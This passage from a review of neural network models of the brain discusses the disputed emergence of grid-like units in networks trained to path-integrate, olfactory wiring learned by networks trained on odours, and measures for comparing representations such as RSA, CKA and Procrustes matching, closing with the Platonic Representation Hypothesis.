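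To train such a network, researchers simulate an animal wandering around a box. The network receives the animal's velocity at each step and estimates its position. Training reduces the difference between this estimate and the correct answer, called the training target. Afterwards, the researchers run the network on long paths and plot each unit's average activity at every place in the box, as they would for a neuron in a rat.

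### Grid-like units in 2018

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, believed they were the first to get grid-like responses by training a recurrent network to navigate. Their network had 100 units, and the activation *xᵢ* of each one changed according to

τ d*xᵢ*/d*t* = −*xᵢ* + Σ *Wᵢⱼ uⱼ* + inputs + bias + noise, where *uᵢ* = tanh(*xᵢ*).

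The first term on the right makes activation fade, while the sum over the other units can sustain it. The network took speed and direction as inputs and had to give the animal's coordinates, *x* and *y*, as its two outputs. Training also penalised large weights and high activity, with the activity penalty standing in for the energy that neurons use.

After training, some units were active at several places arranged in a regular lattice. Others responded along a wall or in parallel bands, and rats have neurons of both kinds. Most of the remaining units had stable but irregular patterns, which are also common in the entorhinal cortex. Wall responses appeared earlier in training than grid-like ones. The order is similar in rats, where border cells are present about two weeks after birth and grid cells mature at about four weeks.

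However, the lattices did not match real grid cells very well. They were roughly rectangular in a square box and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal boxes, whereas a rat's grid cells usually form a triangular lattice even in a square box. Cueva and Wei noted that laboratory rats have presumably experienced spaces of other shapes, and suggested raising rats in a single square box to see whether their grids became square. The grid-like units also did not appear without the penalty on activity, so the task alone did not produce them.

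Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a larger network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal head direction, rather than to output two coordinates. Each simulated place cell had a Gaussian response, which peaked at its preferred location and fell off smoothly with distance. About a quarter of the 512 units in one layer became grid-like. They then built the network into an artificial agent that learned to find goals in virtual mazes and to take shortcuts. They concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

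### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested whether the network was generic. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated box 2.2 metres square, varying the type of network, the training method, the form of the target and many smaller settings. They couldn't try every combination, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have made grid-like units more common than in an unbiased search.

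Their standard for finding a grid was also generous, since a network counted as having one if a single unit had a high enough "grid score". The score comes from correlating a unit's spatial pattern with rotated copies of itself. A hexagonal pattern matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150, so the score is the average of the first two correlations minus the average of the other three. A unit can score well by accident if it has a few symmetrical patches of activity that do not repeat.

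Most of the networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units. Schaeffer and colleagues gave no overall percentage. The form of the target made most of the difference:

| Training target | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| *x* and *y* coordinates | None |
| Distance and direction | None |
| Gaussian bumps | None |
| Gaussian bumps minus wider bumps of equal height | None |
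| The same subtraction, with both sets of bumps normalised | Yes, at suitable widths |
| Normalised bumps, but with varied widths and several fields per output | None |

The normalised version is called a difference of softmaxes. Several of the papers that reported grid-like units described the equal-height version in their text, but their code used the difference of softmaxes.

Whether grids appeared depended on whether the network reported its position as coordinates or as a set of bumps, so training a network to path-integrate is not enough to produce grids. Coordinates can produce grids, as Cueva and Wei had found, but they also used a penalty on activity, which is not among the settings that Schaeffer and colleagues list.

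The resemblance in Banino and colleagues' network was also fragile. They trained it with dropout, which temporarily silences units at random, at a rate of 50 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues removed the dropout, they found no grids, square or hexagonal. They also cite an earlier critique that found the hexagonal patterns indistinguishable from smoothed random noise.

### How a target can contain a grid

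The difference-of-softmaxes target produces grids because of its centre-surround shape, which has little to do with movement. Subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one makes each output active at its preferred location and slightly negative in a ring around it.

Normalisation sets the relative heights of the two bumps. Away from the walls, it gives them equal volumes, so if the narrow bump has a height of 1 and the wide one is twice as wide, the wide one has a height of 0.25. Subtracting the wide bump from the narrow one then gives 0.75 at the centre and −0.07 at a distance of three narrow widths. If both bumps had a height of 1, the difference would be zero at the centre and −0.47 at a distance of two narrow widths, so the output would have no active centre.

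Any spatial pattern is a sum of waves of different wavelengths. When the two bumps have equal volumes, subtracting one from the other cancels the longest waves, and the narrow bump is too smooth to contain the shortest. The targets therefore contain mostly waves in one intermediate band. A network with limited capacity can reproduce them efficiently with units that vary at those wavelengths, and three waves running 60 degrees apart add up to a hexagonal grid. Gaussian bumps have no such band because their longest waves are the strongest.

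Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, had worked out much of this mathematics themselves. In a simplified form, their theory looks for the pattern *g* that minimises

‖*P* − *gg*ᵀ*P*‖² + σ(*g*), with *g*ᵀ*g* = 1.

Here *g* lists one unit's activity at every place in the box, and *P* lists the value of every target at every place. The product *gg*ᵀ*P* is the best reconstruction of the targets from that unit's activity alone, so the first term measures the reconstruction error. The second term, σ(*g*), can penalise negative activity, which favours hexagonal grids over square ones.

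Velocity does not appear in the formula. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) point out in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that a simple network that receives these targets as input and only has to reproduce them can develop grid-like units without receiving a velocity. Path integration is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for grid-like units.

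### The reply and the answer to it

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grids had appeared where their theory predicted them and not elsewhere. By their count, about 10 per cent of the 11,000 networks had grid-like units, but the figure was close to 100 per cent among networks with two properties that the theory requires. They also alleged a normalisation error in the original analysis.

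The low percentage and the high one can both be correct. If 100 of 1,000 networks have the right kind of target, and 95 of those develop grids while none of the others do, the success rate is 9.5 per cent overall and 95 per cent under the right conditions. The overall rate depends on how many networks of each kind the researchers train, so it doesn't measure how natural grids are. More useful questions are whether the conditions are reasonable and whether grids appear reliably under them.

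The evidence on reliability is against the strong version of the theory. The theory predicts a range of relative heights for the narrow and wide bumps that should allow grids. Schaeffer and colleagues found no grids outside that range, as predicted, but they also found few inside it. In a search of 1,086 runs within the range, only one had higher grid scores than the difference-of-softmaxes networks. Two runs that differed from that run only in their random starting point did poorly.

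The two groups also disagreed about the width of the bumps. Sorscher and colleagues reported that grids were robust to changes in width, but they had tested only widths of 11 to 13 centimetres. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths of 8 to 20 centimetres, small changes could make the grids disappear. They repeated the search with 4,096 units instead of 1,024, to match the other group's networks, and got the same result. All of these networks still tracked position accurately.

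Sorscher's group had also released code in which Gaussian targets produced square rather than hexagonal lattices. This code used a more complex network, with 50 per cent dropout, and the lattice units were in a layer outside the recurrent part. Reducing the dropout or lowering the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, made the lattices disappear without harming path integration. Although the theory predicts that non-negative activity favours hexagonal lattices over square ones, networks with non-negative units developed both.

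Neither group now has grounds to say that path integration alone produces grids. The theory still helps explain how the targets can shape a network's units, since it correctly rules out many targets. However, its conditions do not guarantee a grid. Its relevance to animals depends on whether anything in the brain serves as the target.

### What the brain would have to supply

Place cells are the obvious biological candidate for the centre-surround targets, but they match them poorly. Their fields have no negative ring and vary in width, and many cells have several fields. As a population, they also over-represent walls, landmarks and places with rewards, whereas the theory requires the population to represent every location alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the outputs varied widths and several fields each, the networks tracked position just as accurately as before but had no grid-like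 units. In later versions of the theory, the targets might correspond to some other signal in the brain, but this would avoid the problem only if that signal were found.

A referee commenting on *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a recent review of theories about the purpose of grid cells, distinguished two ways to use a trained network. It can support a proposed function by producing grids when the biological constraints are known, or reveal which constraints are needed to produce grids when the function is known. Critics say that Sorscher's group and others tried to do both at once. The problem is like solving one equation with two unknowns, because whenever a network fails to produce grids, the modeller can keep the function and change the constraints.

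Predicting brain recordings hasn't settled the matter either. Nayebi and colleagues reported that networks of this kind predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the networks did well because their activity patterns vary widely, which makes the recordings easier to fit. Their evidence is only preliminary, but this would explain how networks with few grid-like units could predict the recordings so well.

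### Other routes to a grid

Since the dispute began, modellers have increasingly asked what a grid must do besides track position. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) adds the constraint that when an animal moves one centimetre, the network's pattern of activity must change by the same amount whichever direction the animal moves. In experiments with several types of recurrent network, this constraint was crucial for hexagonal grids. It does not specify hexagons, and it is easier to justify than a centre-surround target because an animal would benefit from equally precise information in every direction.

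A second requirement comes from the organisation of real grid cells into modules. All the cells in a module share the same spacing, and the spacings of successive modules differ by a factor of about 1.4. Combining modules lets a few cells identify many places. Suppose an animal moves along a line, and one module has three cells whose pattern repeats every 30 centimetres, while another has four cells whose pattern repeats every 40. The first module alone can't distinguish 0 from 30 centimetres, but the combined pattern repeats only every 120 centimetres, so the seven cells can distinguish 12 positions spaced 10 centimetres apart. Wherever the animal is, a step of 10 centimetres to the right also shifts activity to the next cell in each module, which makes path integration simple.

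The difference-of-softmaxes networks almost always learned a single module, and its spacing depended on the width the modeller chose for the targets. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore rejected claims that such networks predict the spacings found in animals. They proposed that grids might instead result from a combination of requirements, including non-negative activity, path integration, resistance to errors and the ability to represent a very large number of places.

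A later model follows much of this proposal. The network receives only velocities and has no positional target. During training it takes the same steps in different orders and must end with the same activity each time, because the final position is the same. It must also give different positions distinct patterns without spreading those patterns too widely. Networks trained this way can develop several grid modules. These are better evidence than a grid that comes from a centre-surround target, because none of the requirements specifies a spacing. But the modellers knew what grid cells looked like when they chose the requirements, so the model is still an explanation after the fact.

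Besides grid-like units, training on navigation can produce units that resemble place cells. *Decoding the Cognitive map* describes a network that receives velocities and a signal indicating which environment it is in. Its outputs only have to allow accurate decoding of position, yet they develop localised responses like those of place cells. Banino and colleagues had instead supplied place-like responses as the training target.

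### A network trained to smell

In *Evolving the Olfactory System with Machine Learning*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) asked whether training could also produce the wiring of an insect's olfactory system. Flies and mice both sort odour signals by receptor type before mixing them, perhaps because this is a good solution to a problem they share.

The basic network followed the anatomy of the fly. It had 50 receptor types, 500 sensory units (ten for each type), a second layer of 50 units and a third layer of 2,500. Each artificial odour was a list of 50 random numbers, which set how strongly it activated each receptor type. The network had to sort the odours into 100 classes according to which reference odour each one most resembled.

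At first, every sensory unit connected to every second-layer unit. Training weakened most of these connections until sensory units with the same receptor type converged on the same second-layer unit, as sensory neurons with the same receptor type converge on a glomerulus in the fly. Each third-layer unit kept strong connections from only about seven second-layer units, in no obvious pattern. Kenyon cells, the equivalent neurons in the fly, also have about seven inputs.

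The researchers built in some of the resemblance by fixing the order of the layers and their approximate sizes, and by allowing only excitatory connections between these layers. In the basic network, they also gave each sensory unit a single receptor type. When they instead let sensory units start with a mixture of receptors, training left each unit driven mainly by one type. Even the basic network had to learn the convergence and the sparse mixing, since the class labels contained no information about either.

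In networks with more receptor types, each third-layer unit developed more inputs, which fits the larger number of inputs that neurons in a mouse's piriform cortex appear to receive. When a network had to identify an odour and also judge whether it was innately good or bad, it formed separate pathways for the two tasks. Flies also have separate pathways for innate and learned responses to odours.

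The signals may stay separate at the second layer because excitatory weights cannot be negative. Suppose there are two receptor types, with activities *r*₁ and *r*₂, and two second-layer units. If each unit copies one receptor type, the distances between odours stay the same. They also stay the same if the units compute 0.71*r*₁ + 0.71*r*₂ and 0.71*r*₁ − 0.71*r*₂, because this only rotates the pattern, but it requires a negative weight. If every weight must be zero or positive, all the distances are preserved only when each unit copies one type. An excitatory pathway that has to keep the receptor signals distinct, and has only as many units as receptor types, will therefore tend to form glomeruli.

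The resemblance still doesn't show that animals acquire this wiring by learning to classify odours. Auffarth (2011), in *Activity-dependent memory organization in the early mammalian olfactory pathway*, described a model that groups connections when the neurons that send them tend to be active at the same time. This model also forms glomeruli by receptor type, but it uses only these correlations in activity. In animals, evolution and axon growth could produce the same arrangement without anything like the training that Wang and colleagues used.

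The network also leaves out how molecules activate receptors, because its input is receptor responses. *DeepNose* instead trains networks on the structures of molecules and uses what they learn to predict how odours smell to people. Accurate predictions would show that molecular structure contains information about how an odour smells, but a network could make them without organising its units as an animal's olfactory system does.

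### Why the smell result is stronger

The smell result is better evidence than the navigation result that a shared problem leads to shared wiring. The smell networks still resembled animal wiring after several changes to the basic network, and where their wiring changed, it changed in a direction that matched differences between animals. In the navigation networks, changing the form of the training target usually removed the grids, which should not have happened if path integration was the cause. But the smell result has been tested less severely, because Wang and colleagues chose the variations themselves, whereas a rival laboratory searched thousands of settings for failures of the grid result.

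Tracking position requires a network to represent two coordinates, but hundreds of units can encode them in many ways. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that researchers can reliably predict what a population represents from its task, but that the tuning of individual units depends on additional constraints. In the smell network, the restriction to excitatory connections helps determine which arrangement the network learns. Independent evidence supports that restriction, because the sensory axons in a real glomerulus excite the cells they contact. The centre-surround targets also select one arrangement, but nobody has found hippocampal neurons that respond as those targets require.

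## How two sets of representations are compared

Researchers could look for grid cells one unit at a time because a hexagonal pattern is easy to recognise. Most neurons and units have no such distinctive pattern. To compare a brain with a network, or one brain with another, researchers usually present the same stimuli to both and calculate a score for how similar the two sets of responses are. They call this measured similarity "alignment".

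Every similarity score has to ignore some differences between representations. The order of the units can't matter, for example, because no unit in a network is designed to correspond to a particular neuron. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, argue that a measure should ignore exactly the differences that leave two representations equivalent. But which representations count as equivalent depends on the research question.

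### Five measures and one example

The original system in this table has two units, and each pair of numbers gives their responses to one stimulus.

| Stimulus | Original system | Rotated system | Stretched system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | (2.71, 2.71) | (4, 2) |
| B | (2, 3) | (1.29, 2.71) | (2, 3) |
| C | (1, 2) | (1.29, 1.29) | (0, 2) |
| D | (2, 1) | (2.71, 1.29) | (2, 1) |

On a graph with one axis per unit, the original responses form a square centred on (2, 2). The rotated system turns the square by 45 degrees about its centre. The stretched system keeps unit 2's responses the same but doubles the distance of each unit 1 response from that unit's average.

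In the formulas below, *X* is a table of one system's responses, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and *Y* is the corresponding table for the other system. Researchers first subtract each unit's average response from every entry in its column, so the response to A becomes (1, 0) in the original system and (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated one. ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all the entries in a table.

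Single-unit matching pairs each unit in one system with a unit in the other. If *r*(*i*, *j*) is the correlation across stimuli between unit *i* of *X* and unit *j* of *Y*, and each system has *p* units, the score is

(1/*p*) Σ *r*(*i*, π(*i*)),

where π is the pairing that gives the highest total. The score ignores the order of the units, their average activity and the size of their responses. Unit 1's responses are (1, 0, −1, 0) in the original system and (0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71) in the rotated one, which correlate at 0.71. No other pairing gives a higher average, so the score falls from 1 to 0.71. When the systems have different numbers of units, a variant called soft matching lets each unit divide its weight among several partners.

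Linear regression predicts each unit in one system from a weighted sum of all the units in the other. The score is the share of the variation that the best set of weights, *B*, can explain:

*R*² = 1 − min ‖*Y* − *XB*‖² / ‖*Y*‖².

This score is unaffected by any reversible mixing or rescaling of the predicting units. Original unit 1 equals 0.71 times rotated unit 1 plus 0.71 times rotated unit 2, and a similar sum gives original unit 2, so *R*² is 1. The score can depend on which system predicts the other. The original system perfectly predicts a system that contains only unit 1, but that smaller system explains only half of the variation in the original.

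Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't match units at all. It calculates the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli within each system and then correlates the two sets of distances:

RSA = ρ(distances in *X*, distances in *Y*).

Here ρ is usually a rank correlation, which depends only on how the distances rank. In both the original and the rotated system, neighbouring corners of the square are 1.41 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart, so RSA gives 1. RSA does not require matching individual units between systems, so researchers could use it to compare human fMRI with recordings from single neurons in monkeys, as *Representational maps in the brain* describes.

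Klabunde and colleagues note that whether rotation affects RSA depends on the choice of distance. Rotation never changes the straight-line distance between two patterns. But many researchers use the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across units, and rotation can change it. In the original system, the patterns for A and D, (3, 2) and (2, 1), correlate perfectly, so their correlation distance is 0. In the rotated system, A evokes 2.71 in both units, and because this pattern has no variation, its correlation with any other pattern is undefined.

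Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares relations between stimuli, but it uses inner products instead of distances. The inner product of two stimuli multiplies their responses unit by unit and adds the results. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks and showed that its linear form reduces to

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

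where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns. CKA ignores rotation and overall size. In both the original and the rotated system, the inner product is 1 for a stimulus with itself, 0 for neighbours and −1 for opposite corners, so CKA is 1.

Procrustes matching rotates or reflects one system until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the distance that remains:

min ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖, where *Q* can only rotate or reflect.

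Turning the original square by 45 degrees makes it coincide with the rotated one, leaving a distance of 0.

The stretched system gives quite different results:

| Measure | Original and rotated | Original and stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Single-unit matching | 0.71 | 1 |
| Linear regression | 1 | 1 |
| RSA with straight-line distance and ranks | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.86 |
| Procrustes distance (0 means identical) | 0 | 1.41 |

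RSA falls to 0 because A and C are now the farthest pair and B and D are the closest, although the two pairs were equally far apart in the original. CKA stays high because it gives more weight to the direction in which responses vary most. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that suitably standardised versions of RSA and CKA agree when two representations are nearly identical but need not agree otherwise. The difference can be modest in real data. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), the RSA and CKA scores of different parts of the human cortex correlated at 0.91, although early visual areas scored lower with CKA.

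### Labelled lines look like combinatorial codes

The original system resembles a pair of labelled lines. If each unit's resting activity is 2, A and C change only unit 1, while B and D change only unit 2. A later neuron that receives signals only from unit 1 can identify A whenever that unit's activity rises above 2. In the rotated system, unit 1's activity is 2.71 for both A and D, so a later neuron has to compare the two units to tell A from D, as in a combinatorial code.

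Regression, RSA, CKA and Procrustes matching all score these two systems as identical, so none of them could settle the dispute about taste nerves, however much data researchers collected. Single-unit matching detects the difference, but its score of 0.71 doesn't show which system has the labelled lines. Two combinatorial codes with the same tuning would score 1.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that rotation can be ignored because the next layer of a network can reverse it when weighting its inputs, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues reply that ignoring rotation makes no sense when the axes have a fixed meaning. A fibre that always signals sweetness would be such an axis.

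Particular axes may also matter in networks. Each unit separately applies a simple function, called its activation function, to turn its summed input into its output. Rotating the inputs before this step can change the outputs in ways that no later rotation can undo. Khosla and Williams, who introduced soft matching, found that separately trained networks develop units with similar tuning, which would be unlikely if every rotation were equally good.

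Most comparisons also average activity over time, which discards any information encoded in spike timing. Researchers can avoid this by treating each time step as a separate column of the table, but the score then depends on how finely they divide time.

### Noise ceilings

Neurons respond differently each time a stimulus is repeated, so even a perfect model can't predict a recording exactly. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could reach given this noise. If two repeats of a recording correlate at 0.64 and their noise is independent, each repeat correlates with the noise-free response at √0.64 = 0.8. A perfect model would therefore score 0.8, and a model that scores 0.6 has reached 75 per cent of the ceiling.

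In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) checked their ceiling with simulated data for 12 subjects. The model that had generated the data fell within the estimated ceiling range, as it should. A model that falls short of the ceiling is missing something consistent in the data. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) report that recent models rarely reach the ceiling.

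Researchers can estimate a ceiling from repeated trials in one animal or from the similarity between animals. The second method treats individual differences as noise, so it would give a lower ceiling than the first for H1, the blowfly neuron with a different codebook in each fly.

A high ceiling doesn't guarantee that the measurements are right. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared speech models with the acoustic arrangement of vowels, calculated from the two lowest resonances of the speaker's vocal tract. Two halves of these measurements agreed almost perfectly, with a median reliability of 0.997. But if the software consistently mistook one resonance for another, both halves would contain the same error and still agree.

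### Untrained and shuffled baselines

Even a network with random weights can resemble a brain, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activity in almost any network. Scoring an untrained copy of a network shows how much of the trained network's similarity score comes from the inputs and architecture alone.

Khaous and Wisniewski's results show why this matters. They used RSA to compare 27 representations with the arrangement of vowels in 15 languages:

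| Representation | Median RSA score |
|---|---|
| Trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Standard sound-frequency features, with no learning | 0.85 |
| Untrained networks | 0.50 |
| A model trained on images | 0.33 |

An RSA score of 0.90 is not strong evidence for learning, because simple frequency analysis scores 0.85. The difference is only about 9 per cent of the interval between an untrained network's score and a perfect score. The untrained baseline also varies by measure, and was 0.67 with CKA and 0.83 with a Procrustes score on which 1 means identical. A score of 0.85 is therefore well above the untrained baseline for RSA but barely above it for Procrustes.

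A shuffled baseline tests whether a score could arise by chance. Nili and colleagues randomly reassign the stimulus labels in one system, recalculate the score and repeat this many times. In the example, there are 24 ways to assign the four labels to the corners of the square, and eight of them keep the same pairs of stimuli at opposite corners. A third of the shuffles would therefore give an RSA score of 1, so with only four stimuli even a perfect score is no evidence of similarity.

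The shuffled test is a low standard when there are many stimuli, because even an untrained network might pass it. Passing shows only that two systems have something in common, which could be as simple as both responding more strongly to louder sounds.

### Which stimuli, and how many units

Khaous and Wisniewski argue that the choice of stimuli affects a comparison more than the choice of measure does. They repeatedly drew five of the 28 English vowel categories at random and calculated how far the trained models outscored the frequency features. This advantage was about 0.05, but it differed by 0.15 on average between two draws. The choice of vowels mattered more than their number, since increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the average advantage by only 0.005.

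Grouping the stimuli differently also changed the scores. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest gained 0.03, so the coarser grouping made the weak representations look closer to the strong ones. Similarly, in taste research, adding one chemical to the test set produced a new cluster of neurons.

But the title *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* is too sweeping, because the choice of measure affected the ranking of the 16 trained models and frequency features more than the choice of vowels did, except when there were very few categories. With 14 categories, the rankings from two random sets of vowels were similar (a rank correlation of 0.84), while the rankings from RSA and Procrustes for English were less alike (0.64). The choice of vowels had more effect on the size of the differences. The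 experiments with random sets used only English, and researchers don't know whether the same holds for images or odours.

A single score also hides which stimuli two systems agree about. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) used Procrustes matching to rotate many models' representations towards a shared average, then recalculated the average and repeated both steps until it settled. They then scored each stimulus by how closely the models agreed about it. Vision models agreed more about typical pictures of an object than about cluttered or ambiguous ones. These scores were largely unrelated to those from untrained networks, so the pictures alone don't explain the agreement.

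The number of units matters most for flexible measures. With four stimuli, four independent units can fit any set of responses perfectly, even random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that any measure that ignores all reversible linear mixing gives the same score to every representation with at least as many independent units as stimuli. Brain recordings often exceed this limit, because an fMRI scan can include thousands of voxels while a volunteer sees only a thousand pictures.

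Researchers therefore fit the weights on some stimuli and test the predictions on others. They also often use ridge regression, which penalises large weights by minimising

‖*Y* − *XB*‖² + λ‖*B*‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Even so, a network with many varied units gives the regression more to work with, which Schaeffer and colleagues suspected had helped the navigation networks.

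### Mappings that animals need between them

If single-unit matching is too strict and regression too flexible, comparisons between animals might show how much flexibility to allow. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2025) proposes allowing only the mappings needed to predict one animal's responses from another's. The inter-animal transform class is the smallest set of mappings that makes these predictions as accurately as possible. A model passes if it can stand in for one of the animals under the same mappings.

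They first tested this on a simulated population. They trained copies of one vision network that differed only in their random starting weights and in the order of the training images, and treated each copy as an animal. Linear regression predicted the middle layers of one copy from those of another only moderately well. The summed inputs to the units were close to linear mixtures of each other, but the activation function disturbed this relation. The function was

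softplus(*x*) = log(1 + *e*ˣ),

which hardly changes strong inputs but squeezes negative ones towards zero. Inputs of 3 and 5 give 3.05 and 5.01, while inputs of −3 and −5 give 0.05 and 0.01.

Thobani and colleagues therefore reversed the activation function, fitted a linear mapping and applied the function again. This predicted the other copy nearly as well as a much more flexible seven-layer network did. Soft matching predicted it worst, even though the researchers could record every unit they needed.

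A useful mapping must also distinguish one brain area from another. For each area in each animal, Thobani and colleagues calculated

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the average difference from the same area in other animals and *b* is the average difference from other areas. An invented example shows how a strict measure can fail. If it gives *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.8, then *s* is only 0.13, because it finds even the same area very different in two animals. A more flexible measure that gives *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5 has an *s* of 0.6. If a measure is so flexible that everything matches everything, *a* and *b* become equal and *s* falls to 0.

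In recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice, the mapping that allowed for an activation function again predicted best, followed by linear regression and then soft matching. In human fMRI, ridge regression did about as well as the more complicated mapping, perhaps because each voxel averages over many neurons. The mouse result is weaker evidence against single-unit matching than the simulation, because electrodes record only a small sample of neurons and a neuron's best match in another mouse will often be missing from the recording.

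Thobani and colleagues also predict in both directions, since any animal in the population should be able to predict any other. If a brain had only unit 1 from the example and a model had both units, the model would predict the brain perfectly, but the brain would explain only half of the model, which reveals the extra unit. In the human data, several models predicted the brain about equally well, but the brain predicted some of them much better than others. However, this test could penalise a model for a feature that the brain has but the recording missed.

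### Disagreement over strictness

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, reached a different conclusion about flexible mappings. They tested how well seven measures could separate families of vision models, such as those with the same architecture and type of training. They used

*d*′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / typical spread.

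Among 35 models, *d*′ was 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA, 3.59 for soft matching, 2.96 for Procrustes and 2.09 for linear regression. The methods ranked in a similar order when they were used to separate areas of the human visual cortex. However, Thobani and colleagues, using scans from the same project, had found that regression separated the areas better than soft matching did.

The type of regression may explain much of this conflict. Wu, Saha and colleagues used ordinary least squares, which doesn't penalize large weights, while Thobani and colleagues used ridge regression, which does. With many voxels and only 1,000 pictures, ordinary least squares can fit noise and predict responses to new pictures badly. The two groups also used different sets of areas and different formulas for separation. Using both regressions in the same analysis would show whether the problem is flexibility or overfitting.

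Testing a similarity measure by how well it separates model families is also questionable. If two architectures learned the same representation, a good measure should give them a high similarity score, but doing so would lower its result on this test. Separating brain areas is a better test because anatomy and earlier experiments give independent reasons to think the areas differ.

All of these tests used vision, and other sensory systems may need different mappings. A mapping between two blowflies can pair their H1 neurons, but piriform neurons seem to have no individual counterparts in other mice, so a mapping between two mice would have to mix them. Thobani and colleagues suggest an intermediate class of mappings that mixes neurons only within certain groups. Such mappings could also help to test whether taste uses labelled lines. If it does, the responses of one animal's sweet fibres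 should predict those of another's without data from salt or bitter fibres. If adding the other fibres greatly improved the prediction for new stimuli, strict labelled lines would be hard to defend.

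## Whether vision models and visual cortex converge

Vision models with very different designs often predict activity in visual cortex about equally well. One explanation is that all capable systems are approaching the same representation of the world. Another is that the models and the human brain developed under similar conditions. If so, systems that developed under other conditions should differ from both.

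### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and the events they record are like the objects. If the hypothesis is right, a large enough network should be able to recover the same model of those events from either photographs or sentences.

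Huh and colleagues measured alignment by mutual nearest neighbours. For each stimulus, they listed the *k* other stimuli that evoke the most similar responses in each system, then calculated the fraction that appears in both lists. If *k* is 10 and the two lists for a harbour photograph have four images in common, that photograph scores 0.4. The overall score is the average across all stimuli.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training data and training task. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another, while weaker models varied more. The paper also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models'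 arrangement of the pictures. This result is more surprising than the first, because most of these vision models had not been trained on text and the language models had not been trained on pictures.

But the highest score was only 0.16, so the best-aligned models agreed on about 1.6 of every ten neighbours. With *k* = 10 and 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, two unrelated systems would score about 0.01 (10 ÷ 1,023). The best alignment was therefore far above chance but a long way from a shared representation. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

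### Network size and the choice of measure

Larger networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two such effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One comes from width, the number of units in a layer. For CKA, the score that two unrelated layers get by chance grows roughly with the number of units divided by the number of stimuli. This ratio reached 8 in the comparison of pictures and captions. The chance score for mutual nearest neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours and *n* stimuli, so it doesn't depend on width.

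Network depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the best score. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer one gives 288 pairs, and the highest of 288 chance scores will usually be well above their average.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions many times and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that shuffled data exceed only 5 per cent of the time, the corrected score is

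(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score *s* is below τ. An original score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how closely alignment followed the ability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
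| Mutual nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

CKA and Procrustes matching take account of all the distances between stimuli. More capable models therefore have more nearest neighbours in common, but there is much less evidence that they share an overall arrangement of the stimuli. The exact distances between neighbours didn't match across models either. Suppose two networks both place a dog next to a wolf and a car next to a lorry, but the animals are close to the vehicles in one network and far from them in the other. Each stimulus has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, even though their geometries differ.

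Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say it refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it. That seems fair, since Huh and colleagues had relied mainly on mutual nearest neighbours, the measure that survived. But if capable systems were approaching a single representation, their overall geometries should also become more alike, and a correlation of 0.45 is weak evidence that they do.

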